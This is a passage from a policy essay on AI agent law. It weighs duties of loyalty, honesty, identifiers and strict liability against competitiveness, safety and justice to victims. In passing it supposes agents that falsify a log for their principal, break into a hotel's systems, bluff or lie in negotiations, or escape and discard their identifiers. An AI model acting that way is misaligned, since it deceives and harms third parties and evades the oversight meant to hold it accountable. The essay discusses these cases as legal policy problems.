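The Strategy's best defence is that a state could use existing AI throughout its economy, such as ordering agents in bakeries, without seeking to dominate its rivals or building anything they would want to sabotage. A state that felt economically secure might also be less tempted to gamble on superintelligence, and agent law could slow the most reckless uses of agents.

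The separation is hard to maintain in practice, though. Sales of ordinary agents pay for data centres that can also train more powerful models, and rivals may be unable to tell the two uses apart. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the difficulty of seeing what other states are doing is a bigger problem for deterrence than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If so, fast commercial growth could look more threatening than it is. This seems a serious problem for the competitiveness chapter as a whole, but a smaller one for agent law, which speeds adoption only a little.

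### Safety in the Strategy's own table

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves treat agent law partly as a safety measure, since their table of threats lists the duty of loyalty as a response to the gradual erosion of human control. In Mowshowitz's summary of this threat, people will hand over control voluntarily because anyone who doesn't use AI as much as possible may become uncompetitive. Competition therefore causes the threat, and loyal agents are supposed to limit the damage.

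If agent law speeds up adoption, it also speeds up the process that the duty of loyalty is meant to counter. The duty might still help on balance, because the haulage manager can object if his agent has to keep him informed. But if the agent sends him 500 accurate reports a day, he will stop reading them, and control will pass to the agent even though it has not been disloyal.

Little published criticism deals with this part of the Strategy. Most critics, like the one at AI Frontiers, have concentrated on deterrence. Mowshowitz is the main exception. He writes that the competitiveness section "feels somewhat tacked on", finds gaps in the legal proposal, and thinks the discussion of political stability only touches on problems too large for the paper. But he treats the need for competitiveness as beyond dispute and asks only how to achieve it, not whether it is a good reason for imposing duties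 on agents.

### Five measures and three reasons

A legislator could support the same measure for the sake of competitiveness, safety or justice to victims. The table compares what each reason implies.

| Measure | Competitiveness | Safety | Justice to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on illegal acts | For, if it also binds domestic competitors and foreign sellers | For, especially for government agents | For, if a breach gives the victim a claim |
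| No known falsehoods | Mixed; buyers gain confidence, but sellers can't bluff | For | For, when the lie caused a loss |
| Loyalty to the principal | For; people will delegate more to a loyal agent | For, but only within the law | For principals; little help to strangers |
| Identifiers | For; traders and insurers need them | For, though an escaped agent could discard its own | For; victims learn whom to sue |
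| Strict liability | Uncertain; depends on the amount | For, if companies can pay | For, very strongly |

Identifiers have the broadest support, since people who disagree about why agent law matters can still agree on them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law governing human agents already encourages them to disclose whom they work for, so that liability falls on the right party. An AI agent's identifier would likewise let the hotel see whom the agent works for. It would also help an insurer price the travel agency's policy and an investigator find out who should shut the agent down. Agreeing on privacy and on who keeps the register might be harder.

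All three reasons also support the ban on illegal acts. Kolt points out that California's and New York's safety laws for advanced models already mention conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Legislators can therefore use the comparison with humans without first deciding whether software can be guilty. The reasons lead to different conclusions when breaking the law is profitable and the victims are abroad. If an agent's small breaches of Brazilian privacy law earned money for an American company, competitiveness would give Congress a reason to ignore them.

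All three reasons support loyalty only if it has a limit. An agent loyal only to the haulage manager would falsify the log. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a version of loyalty in which an AI system must act strictly in its users' best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. That limit would protect other road users too, even if the manager lost some deliveries as a result.

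The reasons for agent law conflict more over the rule against lying. The rule protects the man buying the hatchback, and it gives an investigator more reason to believe what an agent reports about its own actions. But an American company's agent that can't bluff may get worse prices from foreign agents that can. Whether the country gains depends on whether foreign buyers will pay more to deal with an honest agent. If they won't, someone who supports the rule only for competitiveness should want an exception for negotiations.

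The goals of competitiveness, safety and justice conflict most over strict liability. Moderate liability appears to have encouraged research in other industries and very high liability to have discouraged it, so a lawmaker seeking competitiveness would choose a moderate amount, perhaps with a cap. A lawmaker seeking safety would choose whatever amount makes developers most careful, with enough insurance to make the threat of paying real. One seeking justice would have victims compensated in full, even if a lower payment would have made the developer just as careful.

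Suppose the travel agency's agent had broken into a small hotel in Portugal instead. The Portuguese owner would have lost $80,000 in the same way as the American one, and the agent would be just as dangerous. Justice and safety would both be reasons to make the American companies pay. A Congress that cared only about national strength would have no reason to make them pay, unless it expected Portugal to stop buying American agents or to refuse American hotels the same protection.
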